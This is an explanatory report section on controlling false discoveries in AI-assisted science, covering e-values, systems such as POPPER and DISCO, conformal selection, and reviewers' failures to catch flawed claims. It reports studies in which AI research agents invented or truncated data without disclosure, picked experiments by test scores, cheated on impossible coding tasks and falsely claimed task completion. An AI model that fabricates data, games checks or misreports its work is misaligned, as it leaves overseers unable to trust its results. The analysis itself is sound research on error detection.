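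The main drawback of this rule is delay. A signal's strength grows with the square root of the amount of data, so reaching five standard deviations takes about 2.8 times as much data as reaching three. Two teams at the Large Hadron Collider saw hints of the Higgs boson at around three standard deviations in December 2011 and announced the discovery the following July. The rule would have done much more harm if they had been unable to collect more data, because an experiment in which a real particle typically produces an excess of three standard deviations would reach five only about 2% of the time.

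The physicist Louis Lyons has argued that the threshold should vary with how large the search is and how surprising the claim would be. Even a strict threshold protects only against false findings caused by chance. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of six standard deviations. The main cause was a badly connected fibre-optic cable.

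Geneticists who search the whole genome for variants associated with a trait usually require a p-value below 5×10⁻⁸. This threshold is a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by a million tests. Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas proposed it in 1996 for a search of about that size. Later studies estimated that testing all the common variants in people of European ancestry is equivalent to roughly a million independent tests, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together.

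Earlier genetic studies often tested a few favoured genes at much looser thresholds. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

Many real associations did not meet the stricter threshold until studies grew. In 2010, a study of about 180,000 people found 180 regions of the genome associated with height. In 2022, a study of 5.4 million people found more than 12,000 associated variants. A test with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 needs about five times as much data to keep that power at 5×10⁻⁸. That is a modest requirement for a threshold a million times stricter, provided the data exist.

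The genetic threshold also accounts for every common variant that anyone might test, so a reader does not need to know how many a particular team tried. A threshold for an AI system's hypotheses about wheat cannot be set in the same way, because nobody can count all the hypotheses the system might propose.

### Deciding when to stop testing

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the rule for when to stop collecting data is fixed in advance. An agent that checks the p-value after each batch of data and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 has several chances to get a false positive. With ten evenly spaced checks, it would accept about 19% of false hypotheses instead of 5%.

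*E-values* solve this problem. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and, if there is no effect, averages at most 1. It works like the stake of an agent that starts with $1 and bets at fair odds that the effect exists. If there is no effect, the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The agent can therefore stop testing at any time and accept the hypothesis if the stake has reached $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false positive. To combine a series of tests, the agent multiplies their e-values.

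One formula for converting a p-value into an e-value is e = 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20. The test loses power, but in exchange researchers can stop at any time.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that uses e-values to test hypotheses written in ordinary language. One AI agent designs a test of something the hypothesis implies, and another writes and runs the code to get a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. For an error limit of 10%, it accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10 before the budget for tests runs out.

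In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test looked for physical interactions between the relevant proteins and found no evidence (p = 1), which cut the running total from 1 to 0.5. The second found that the genes' activity was correlated across tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value but appears, from the later figures, to have halved the total. The fourth linked rare variants of the gene to immune traits (p = 0.00047), which brought the total to 30.78, above 10.

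POPPER's guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- If the main hypothesis is false, none of the effects that the agent tests for exist. A test breaks this assumption if it can succeed for an unrelated reason.
- The agent chooses each test without seeing the data that the test will use. POPPER shows the agent that designs the tests only descriptions of the datasets, such as their column names.
- The decision to stop depends only on evidence already collected.

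Huang and colleagues shuffled real data to create false hypotheses and ran POPPER on three collections with an error limit of 10%. POPPER passed 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and detected 58% to 64% of the true ones. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, passed 17% to 31% of the false ones. On one of the collections, nine computational biologists had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. Nine people are too few to show that POPPER and human experts perform equally well.

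The mathematical guarantee does not hold if the agents violate its assumptions. Without its component for screening out irrelevant tests, POPPER passed up to 34% of the false hypotheses. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, it passed 78% in one collection.

POPPER also limits the error rate for each hypothesis separately. Huang and colleagues left control of the false discovery rate to future work. If POPPER tested the 10,000 wheat hypotheses with 60% power and a 10% false-positive rate, it would accept 60 true hypotheses and 990 false ones, so about 94% of its findings would be false.

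### Controlling a whole batch or stream

A laboratory can control the false discovery rate with e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that uses e-values. With K hypotheses and a limit of α, e-BH accepts the k hypotheses with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which each of those e-values is at least K/(kα). For e-BH to accept 20 of 10,000 hypotheses at a limit of 10%, each of the 20 needs an e-value of at least 5,000. Unlike the original procedure, e-BH remains valid however the tests depend on one another.

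In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied e-BH to AI agents that look for patterns in other AI models' behaviour, such as an image generator drawing too many cats of one colour. Without statistical control, an average of at least 40% of each method's reported patterns were false, and for some methods nearly all were. Adding e-BH lowered the average to about the 10% target but also removed 36% of the true discoveries.

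Standard e-BH needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and setting it too high reduces statistical power. The team's method, DISCO, adjusts to the number the agent actually tests. To keep this valid, DISCO reveals only rough categories of earlier results to the agent that picks the next hypothesis, and it stops testing a hypothesis after a set number of rounds or once the evidence is very strong. DISCO found more true patterns than the comparable methods while staying within the 10% limit. The researchers had no list of true patterns, so they estimated the error rates by retesting each claim with 100 new queries. Retesting is quick with an AI model, but a wheat laboratory might have to wait a season for new data.

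Sometimes a laboratory has to decide on each hypothesis before it sees the next. *Online control* gives each test a share of a fixed error budget and adds to the budget after each discovery. In one such rule, e-LOND, test number t gets the allowance

αγ(R + 1)

Here α is the limit on the false discovery rate, R is the number of hypotheses accepted so far, and γ is the weight chosen in advance for that test. The weights add up to at most 1. The laboratory accepts the hypothesis if its e-value is at least 1 divided by the allowance. A long run of failures makes the next discovery harder to accept. Suppose α is 10% and the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, with 1/110 for the tenth test. The first hypothesis needs an e-value of 20. The tenth needs 1,100 if the laboratory has accepted nothing so far, but only 220 if it has accepted four.

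In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) simulated a system that repeatedly proposes changes to an AI model and adopts the ones that seem to help. Each adopted version becomes the baseline for the next proposal, so a false success affects everything that follows. When none of 500 proposals was a real improvement, a test that was valid for each proposal on its own still led to at least one false adoption in 99.9% of runs. When 5% of proposals were real improvements, the online rule e-LOND detected 62% of them and a newer online rule, e-LORD, detected 89%, both with false discovery rates below 0.1%. These results come from a single-author preprint, and real research may be less orderly than the simulation.

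E-values can also help a laboratory estimate how many of an agent's decisions were right when there is no answer key. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, calculate upper and lower bounds on that number by weighing the evidence for and against each decision. They build on the statistician John Storey's older method for p-values. If a hypothesis is false, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so doubling the share of p-values above 0.5 estimates the share of false hypotheses. In the wheat example, this estimate would be about 99%, give or take one percentage point if the tests are independent. The laboratory could tell that its base rate was closer to 1% than 10%, but not whether it was 1% or 0.1%.

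### Selecting candidates from predictions

Drug researchers often have a model's predictions for thousands of molecules but can afford to test only a few. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) introduces *conformal selection*, a method for choosing a shortlist while limiting the false discovery rate. It works with any prediction model.

The laboratory keeps a calibration set of molecules that it has tested but did not use to train the model. In the simplest version, it gives each new molecule a p-value by counting the inactive calibration molecules that the model scored higher than the new one. If there are four of these in a calibration set of 999, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The laboratory then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all the new molecules.

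Jin and Candès tested this on a collection of 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, about 3% of which were active. They first selected compounds using ordinary prediction sets, which contained the right answer 90% of the time across all compounds. About 80% of the selected compounds were inactive, because those sets are right on average but not necessarily for the compounds that look most promising. Conformal selection kept close to its limits, but the strict ones missed most of the active compounds:

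| Limit on false discoveries | Actual rate | Share of active compounds found | Compounds selected (of about 8,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 8% | 26 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17% | 64 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41% | 240 |

These limits hold only if the calibration molecules and the new ones are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they could have come from the same random draw. Drug discovery often breaks this condition, because chemists want molecules unlike the ones they have already tested. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) tested conformal selection on molecules with new scaffolds, the core structures to which chemists attach other groups. When the calibration molecules shared scaffolds with the training data, the actual false discovery rate was 29.8% at a limit of 10%. When the calibration molecules also had new scaffolds, the rate was 13.9%,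 which is statistically consistent with the limit, but two thirds of the runs selected nothing. The shortlists were also barely more accurate than taking the same number of molecules from the top of the model's ranking, so conformal selection mainly helps a laboratory decide how far down the ranking to go.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that it is unnatural to assume candidates are exchangeable when a model generates them, as in the design of new proteins. Its method limits risk by controlling how the model generates candidates. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends selection to other measures of risk and tests it on drug data after estimating how the new molecules differ from the old. This estimate requires enough overlap between the two groups, which is least likely for the most original candidates.

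### Where the methods break down

All these corrections depend on knowing how many hypotheses or analyses an agent tried. A p-value of 0.01 means little if it is the best of a thousand, whereas a valid proof is just as valid after a thousand failed attempts. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an agent analysing company experiments can check another metric or time period in seconds. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent fitted 100 statistical models to a dataset and reported one, at a cost of about $1.68. A laboratory can have its software log every test, but a reader of the final report cannot make the correction if the agent reports only the result it selected.

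Miao and colleagues propose an *m-value*, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses. When they applied it to human teams' analyses of one immigration dataset, 13.5% of the reported results were among the most extreme 5% of possible results. The m-value can show that a result is unusual, but not that it is false, and it depends on which analyses the agents consider reasonable.

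Researchers can also preregister a study by committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. This is harder to enforce when the data come from a language model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that a researcher can run a released model at any time, including before registering the analysis. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that developers have not yet released.

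Using the same data to choose and test a candidate is a separate source of false findings. In one of Guo's simulations, a worthless candidate passed in 0.05% of trials when the system had chosen it before seeing the test data. When the system used those data to pick the best of 64 variants and then tested the winner on them, the winner passed in 3.8% of trials. Testing the winner on new data brought the rate back to 0.06%. An agent can therefore explore one dataset freely if the laboratory keeps another hidden from it for the final test. In fields that rely on a few public datasets, however, earlier papers based on the hidden data may already have shaped the hypothesis.

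Many claims have no p-value, such as a proposed mechanism for a disease or a new way of classifying patients. Genevera Allen, a data scientist then at Rice University, gave the example of programs that sort data into groups, which find however many groups the user requests. She suggested altering the data at random many times to see whether the same groups keep appearing, according to Science News' *Why a data scientist warns against always trusting AI's scientific discoveries* (2019). This can expose an unstable result, but a flaw in how researchers collected the data would produce the same false groups every time.

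*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents that only analyse existing data can try many models and statistical tests, but cannot run the experiment that could prove a claim wrong.

Even when a claim has a p-value, an agent may have calculated it with the wrong test. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in a cancer dataset but still used linear regression, which outliers can distort, and reported a false discovery. A stricter threshold may not remove such errors, because a faulty analysis can produce an extremely small p-value. Ioannidis added a bias term to his formula to account for false hypotheses that become findings for reasons other than chance. If 1% of the 9,900 false wheat hypotheses passed because of bias, the laboratory would have 99 false findings however strict its threshold. Even if it also detected all 100 true hypotheses,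 about half of its findings would be wrong.

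## Why some errors escape detection

Faulty analysis can pass any statistical threshold, so someone has to check the work to find it. How much a check misses depends on the kind of error as well as on the check. A referee who catches nearly every arithmetic error may miss almost every case in which an author repeated an experiment ten times and reported only the best result.

### Right results with wrong explanations

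A claim can be correct in every case tested so far and still rest on a false explanation. People discover the error only when they rely on the explanation under new conditions.

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave AI agents a physics problem that could reveal this. The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in glacial ice, and had to find out whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so light from one short stretch of its path reaches the detector in a sharp burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving within a nanosecond of the first, which averaged 37% for muons and 17% for electrons at 10 metres.

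Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the problem 20 times, and two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, four times each. The table shows the number of runs in which Eulig confirmed the result by recomputing it, but the agent's explanation contradicted its own data or went beyond what the data supported.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
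| The question and a five-step procedure, including a section on what could be wrong | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| The question and the one-nanosecond measure | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Two measures to compare and partly false background notes | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

Of the Claude agents given only the question, the three that went wrong had noticed that early light matters, but they measured it as the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, averaging 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents explained that the compact electron shower produces a sharper burst, but the one-nanosecond measure shows on the same data that muons do.

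The agents' measure reflected brightness. A typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. With 114 photons, a few are likely to arrive very late, which stretches the time range and puts most of the light in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both kinds of event produce only about four photons, the measure averaged 51% for both.

Researchers often guard against false patterns by testing them on *held-out data*, which they set aside at the start. That would not have helped here, because events held out from the 10-metre runs have the same difference in brightness, so the agents' measure separates them too. Held-out data can show that a pattern is more than a fluke of one sample, but they come from the same conditions as the rest of the data. Eulig accepts that testing results alone is enough when people will use a method only in the conditions where they tested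 it, but scientific claims usually extend beyond those conditions.

The three agents noticed that their measure weakened with distance and limited their claims accordingly. Their explanation was still false, and a researcher who used it to design a better detector would have looked for the wrong feature.

One of the agents with the false background notes was honest about one claim but not another. It rejected the notes' claim that electrons produce more early light because the claim contradicted its data. It then chose the overall spread of arrival times as its measure, saying that muon light has a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. Its own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.5 for electrons.

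Eulig tests an explanation by using it to predict the result under a neighbouring condition, such as a different distance, that the agent did not use to support it. This check exposed four of the seven wrong explanations, using data already in the agents' own results. Eulig found the other three only by recomputing the one-nanosecond measure, which requires already knowing the right measure. Eulig devised both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new claims. A wrong explanation can also pass the first check if its prediction happens to be correct under the condition tested.

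The study covers one simulated detector, and one person classified all the runs. In the three open-ended cases, the faulty explanation concerned a supporting measure rather than the agent's main one. The study is good evidence that the failure happens, but it does not show how often. Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond this task. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others have found that a model can get its intermediate steps right and its answer wrong, or the reverse. Models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still reach correct answers.

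### Flaws that a finished paper hides

Readers of a paper usually cannot see the datasets its author passed over or the runs that failed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for flaws that this can hide in the work of Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and the systems had to build a program that learned a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", for accepting or rejecting rows.

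The researchers tested whether the systems would choose easy tests for themselves. They offered them 20 datasets in five grades of difficulty, with random names and in random order, and asked them to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across the grades when it had no information about difficulty. When its instructions included the best previous score on each dataset, which reveals the easy ones, 47% of its choices came from the easiest grade.

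Machine-learning researchers divide their data into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the method, and a test set that they should use only once, for the final score. *Data leakage* occurs when information from the test set gets into the earlier stages. Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by randomly reversing 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that a method without leakage could not be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively. They ran both systems 20 times each and found no sign that either had used the test labels.

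The impossible scores that Undark reported had a different cause. In five runs, AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data, and four of those runs scored 97% to 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and neither paper disclosed it. An impossible score is a useful warning, but these errors do not always produce one. Agent Laboratory's run on invented data scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so the score alone would not have raised suspicion. The reason recorded in the logs for inventing data was faster training or prototyping.

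The researchers also tested for *metric misuse*, reporting whichever measure of success looks best. They defined two equally reasonable measures, one giving more weight to rows with varied shapes and the other to rows with varied colours, and altered the test data to make one look worse. They found no evidence that the systems deliberately picked the flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on the order of the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not the result was flattering. AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in about 40% of its runs and substituted its own.

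The systems showed the clearest bias when choosing which experiment to build on or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, selecting ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment by the other two measures had the worst test score. A system that followed good practice would ignore the change, because the test score should play no part in the choice.

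| Experiment the system selected | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82% |
| Best on training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation, original test scores | 1% | 0% |
| Worst on training and validation, reversed test scores | 10% | 49% |

Readers of the finished paper would see a good test score with no sign that the system had picked it from several. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters by asking an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each of the four flaws in a set of 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. With the paper alone, it did little better than guessing:

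| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 74% |
| Miss rate | 53% | 22% |
| False alarm rate | 44% | 30% |

Suppose 20% of projects are flawed. A reviewer with these error rates who sees only the paper would reduce that share to about 19%. A reviewer who also sees the logs and code would reduce it to about 7%. Human experts might do better than this model, but the researchers told the model which flaw to look for and planted some of the flaws themselves, and a real reviewer would not have that help.

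Logs do not catch every error, because code can be wrong without failing visibly. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites a study that found that 35% of the code written by language models was less robust than code written by people, mostly because it lacked checks for unusual conditions. Without such a check, a program may finish and produce a wrong number.

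The systems' developers have partly accepted the criticism. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in the journal Science, quotes Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, as saying that the "core findings are worth taking seriously" and that such systems already come with warnings that people must oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, who co-developed AI Scientist, said he does not advocate publishing the systems' output as it stands. But researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step, and Shah said that finding the problems had taken "a lot of sleuthing". NDTV also reports Shah as saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The study more cautiously attributes the invented data to feedback inside the systems that seems to favour shortcuts to high scores.

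### Sound parts that make a false whole

Reviewers often check work part by part and can miss errors in how the parts fit together. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries never match. One step swaps colours in two areas of the map. Each swap works on its own, but the first can alter the map so that the second fails. Percy Heawood pointed out the mistake in print eleven years later.

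Some AI output has plausible details but is wrong as a whole, such as a predicted molecule with an impossible overall structure. A collection of studies can be wrong in the same way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Developers have to combine many results into one judgment about whether a new model is safe before they release it. The paper points out that this judgment can be badly wrong even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, because the results may share methods and assumptions.

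Suppose ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their failures are independent, all ten will miss it about one time in ten million. But if all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them fail when it is false, the chance that all ten miss the fault is at least 5%. Reviewers can check for this by listing the assumptions behind each piece of evidence. If the same assumption is on every list, more evidence that depends on it will add little.

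### Long arguments with no suspicious step

Referees rarely have time to check every step of a long argument with equal care, so they look for signs of trouble, such as a vague phrase. Suppose a proof has 500 steps, one of which is wrong, and the referee can check 50 thoroughly. The referee has a good chance of finding the error if the wrong step is among the 50 that look most doubtful, but only a 10% chance of checking that step at all if it looks like the others.

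A language model can write a false step as smoothly as a true one, so many of the usual signs of error are missing. One sign that remains is a brief treatment of the step that the rest of the argument depends on. This was common in the second round of First Proof. Referees can also check whether the same argument would prove something they know to be false.

When a step is unclear, a referee can question a human author. Nick Katz spent the summer of 1993 checking part of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem line by line and sending Wiles questions. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one led to a gap that took about a year to repair. Mo argues that questioning AI agents is a much weaker safeguard, because their answers may not reflect how they reached the result and they have no reputation to lose. Agents can also work unsupervised for days or weeks, producing records too long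 for a scientist to review.

Bowkis and colleagues raise the possibility that some future AI-generated arguments will use ideas no human can follow, so that even a referee with unlimited time could not find an error in them. Nobody knows whether useful results will take this form. If they do, a laboratory will have to rely on testing the conclusions in other ways.

### Late or missing feedback

Researchers discover many errors only when later work fails. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The correction was slow, but physicists could safely wait for it. Developers who wrongly conclude that an advanced AI system is safe may learn of the mistake only after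 releasing the system.

Slow feedback also makes an error rate look lower than it is. Suppose a laboratory accepts 100 AI-generated claims in its first year and doubles the number each year. One claim in five is wrong, and each error takes three years to discover. After five years, the laboratory has accepted 3,100 claims and knows of 60 errors, so its error rate appears to be about 2%. It would get the right figure by counting only the 300 claims that are old enough for their errors to have been discovered, of which 60, or 20%, were wrong.

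A low apparent error rate can lead people to check less. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, describes a loop in organisations that use language models for difficult decisions. If people cannot easily see a tool's errors, they trust it too much, supervise it less, and then use it more widely. The paper is about policy and planning and is more argument than measurement, but a laboratory with an apparent error rate of 2% would have the same reason to check less.

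For each important claim, a laboratory can write down what event would reveal an error and when that event is likely to happen. If nobody can name such an event, the absence of known errors is not evidence that the claim is right.

### Missed discoveries

When a system overlooks a true result, it makes no claim for anyone to check. In Eulig's experiment, for example, all five Claude agents that followed the five-step procedure calculated some version of the share of light that arrives early. This measure works best with a window of half a nanosecond to two nanoseconds, but four of the five tried only windows of five nanoseconds or more. These longer windows mixed the early burst with later light, so the measure looked weak and the agents dropped it, mostly in favour of counting photons. Two of the five had worked out the correct physics, which implies a narrow window, but still did not choose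 one.

None of these five agents gave a wrong explanation for its final measure, so by that standard they outperformed the agents with no procedure. A laboratory that counted only false claims would have preferred them and never known what the agents had missed. All five agents that received the formula found that it worked, which shows that they could use the right measure but doesn't show whether they could discover it.

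A wrong explanation can cause researchers to miss a discovery. If it leads them to expect the wrong result at a new distance or energy, they may not recognise a surprising result there, or may explain it away.

A negative result is suspect if the system tried only one setting, or only coarse ones. To estimate how much a system misses, a laboratory can plant known effects in its data and count how many the system reports. If the laboratory plants 50 and the system reports 30, it has missed 40%. The true miss rate may be higher, because people can plant only the kinds of effect they have already thought of.

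### Readers who overestimate what they understand

Readers who feel they understand a result have less reason to question it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI tools can make people feel they understand something when they don't. People find simple and quantitative explanations satisfying, and AI tools are good at supplying them. But experiments have shown that feeling satisfied by an explanation is not a reliable sign of having understood it.

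Messeri and Crockett call one such mistake the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something more thoroughly than they do. For example, a scientist whose model predicts a disease with 97% accuracy may conclude that it shows what causes the disease. But even a very accurate model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data. Scientists who use AI outside their own specialism are at particular risk, because they may not recognise a result that is too good to be true.

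Two other illusions concern whole fields. In the *illusion of exploratory breadth*, scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools. Similarly, when online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires, which are easy to put online, became more common than measurements of behaviour. In the *illusion of objectivity*, scientists treat a tool as having no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

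Messeri and Crockett compare a field in which every laboratory uses the same tools to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to disease. They do not expect better models to solve this problem and suggest that more convincing ones could make it worse.

Messeri and Crockett argue from psychology and the history of science, and their article does not measure how often scientists who use AI have these illusions. Much of the evidence comes from other groups, such as students in one study who overestimated their own knowledge when they answered test questions with AI assistance. Specialists checking work in their own field may be harder to mislead, and Messeri and Crockett regard some uses of AI within a researcher's expertise as low-risk.

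Readers can test their understanding of a result by trying to explain it without the tool. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and then to explain how the devices work. People's ratings fell after they tried to explain. A scientist could try to explain an AI-generated mechanism in the same way, and also predict what would happen if one part of it changed.

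### Errors selected by a check

Some errors that a check misses arise by accident. Others are *optimised errors*, which arise because developers train a system to pass the check or because the system keeps trying until something passes. A laboratory can measure the miss rate for accidental errors on one sample of wrong candidates and use it for the next. That rate is too low for optimised errors, because training and search remove the errors the check can catch and leave those it can't.

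Suppose a system produces 1,000 correct candidates and 1,000 wrong ones. The check passes every correct candidate and catches 950 of the wrong ones, so its miss rate is 5%. The developers then train the system on the check's verdicts, and nine tenths of the errors that the check could catch disappear. The table shows two things that might have happened to those 855 candidates:

| | Before training | After training, if all 855 became correct | After training, if a third became errors the check misses |
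|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 1,855 | 1,570 |
| Wrong and caught | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong and missed | 50 | 50 | 335 |
| Total that pass | 1,050 | 1,905 | 1,905 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 34% | 78% |
| Residual error rate | 5% | 3% | 18% |

The miss rate rises in both cases, but the residual error rate falls in the first, where the system has improved, and more than triples in the second. The laboratory cannot use the check's results to tell which case it is in, because 1,905 candidates pass in both. If it still assumed a miss rate of 5%, it would conclude that only about 0.3% of the passing candidates were wrong.

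Search has a similar effect without any training. If a system makes 20 wrong attempts at a problem and the check independently misses 5% of wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Aletheia revised its proofs and resubmitted them to its own checker, which may help explain why so many of the approved answers were flawed. The problem is worse when the checker misses the same kinds of errors as the generator. Luo and colleagues demonstrated the effect more directly by reversing test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 then selected that experiment nearly half the time.

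Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where people rely on their own judgment to check the work. Developers train language models partly on human approval, so a model learns to produce work that looks right to the people who judge it. On questions where those people make systematic mistakes, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones they are least likely to notice, even if the model has no intention to deceive. Human researchers also write for the approval of referees, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems face more of this pressure. They add that AI systems can make mistakes unlike those of people, which referees have not learned to look for. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

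Nobody has measured this effect on hard research tasks, so it remains a prediction there. The available figures come from errors that someone caught. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that tried to correct faults such as deception in AI models and were scored on set benchmarks. It reports detecting and excluding cheating in 2.4% of cases, which is a minimum because it leaves out any cheating that went undetected.

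A laboratory can look for optimised errors by keeping a second, different check, which stays useful only while it plays no part in training or selection. If scores on the first check keep rising while scores on the second stay flat, the system is probably learning to pass the first check without getting better at the work. The laboratory should also measure the miss rate again on the system's current output, because a figure from before training no longer applies.

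### Where each condition matters most

The entries in this table are judgments based on the cases above and on how each field works, not measurements.

| Condition | Mathematics | Computational science | Laboratory science | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right result, wrong explanation | Mainly conjectures based on numerical patterns | Models that people use outside the tested range | Drugs that work for a different reason than researchers think | Methods that raise a score for unknown reasons |
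| Flaws hidden by the paper | Minor, because readers can check the proof itself | Coding faults and unreported choices of data | Discarded samples and unreported repeats | Undisclosed data and selection on test scores |
| Sound parts, false whole | Steps that work separately but not together | Linked models with conflicting assumptions | Several experiments that rely on one faulty instrument | Safety tests that share an assumption |
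| Long arguments | Severe for proofs of 100 pages or more | Analyses with hundreds of small choices | Less severe if an experiment can test the conclusion directly | Agent runs that last days or weeks |
| Late or missing feedback | Severe for results that nobody uses | Severe where no observations exist to test a prediction | Years, if only a clinical trial would reveal the error | Fast for benchmark scores, possibly too late for safety claims |
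| Missed discoveries | Promising approaches that a system abandons | Effects hidden by coarse settings | Good candidates that nobody tests | Ideas that a system drops after one weak trial |
| Overestimated understanding | Smooth proofs, and formal statements that do not mean what readers assume | Accurate predictions that readers take for explanations | Neat mechanisms for complicated diseases | High scores that readers take for general ability |
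| Errors selected by a check | Proofs that a system revises until an AI checker approves | Models that developers tune to one dataset | Molecules that look good only to the model that scored them | Systems that developers train on human approval |

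## Checking mathematical results by formal proof

Most checks become less reliable when a system keeps trying until something passes. Mathematicians can largely avoid this problem by using a *proof assistant*, a program that reads a theorem and its proof as computer code and accepts the proof only if every step follows logically. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, illustrates formal proof with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. The user first defines n as odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. The user then writes the statement "if n is odd, then n × n is odd" in Lean. To prove it, the user must supply a whole number m such that n × n = 2m + 1. The number 2k² + 2k works, because (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

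Users rarely write out every inference. They give commands called *tactics*, such as one that simplifies an equation, and Lean expands these into a complete record of the proof. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each inference in that record. The kernel should reject a wrong step whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. The kernel could contain a bug, but users can export a proof and check it with separate software.

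The miss rate of Lean's kernel is close to zero, so almost no wrong proofs pass, even when few of a system's proofs are correct. The false alarm rate is much higher, because mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that other specialists can fill in, and Lean rejects a correct proof if those steps are missing. A failed check is therefore weak evidence that a theorem is false.

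A formal proof also helps readers who do not know the author. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which mathematicians cannot personally verify every result they need, so they rely on people they know and journals they trust. With a formal proof, they can build on a result wherever it appeared.

### What the kernel does not check

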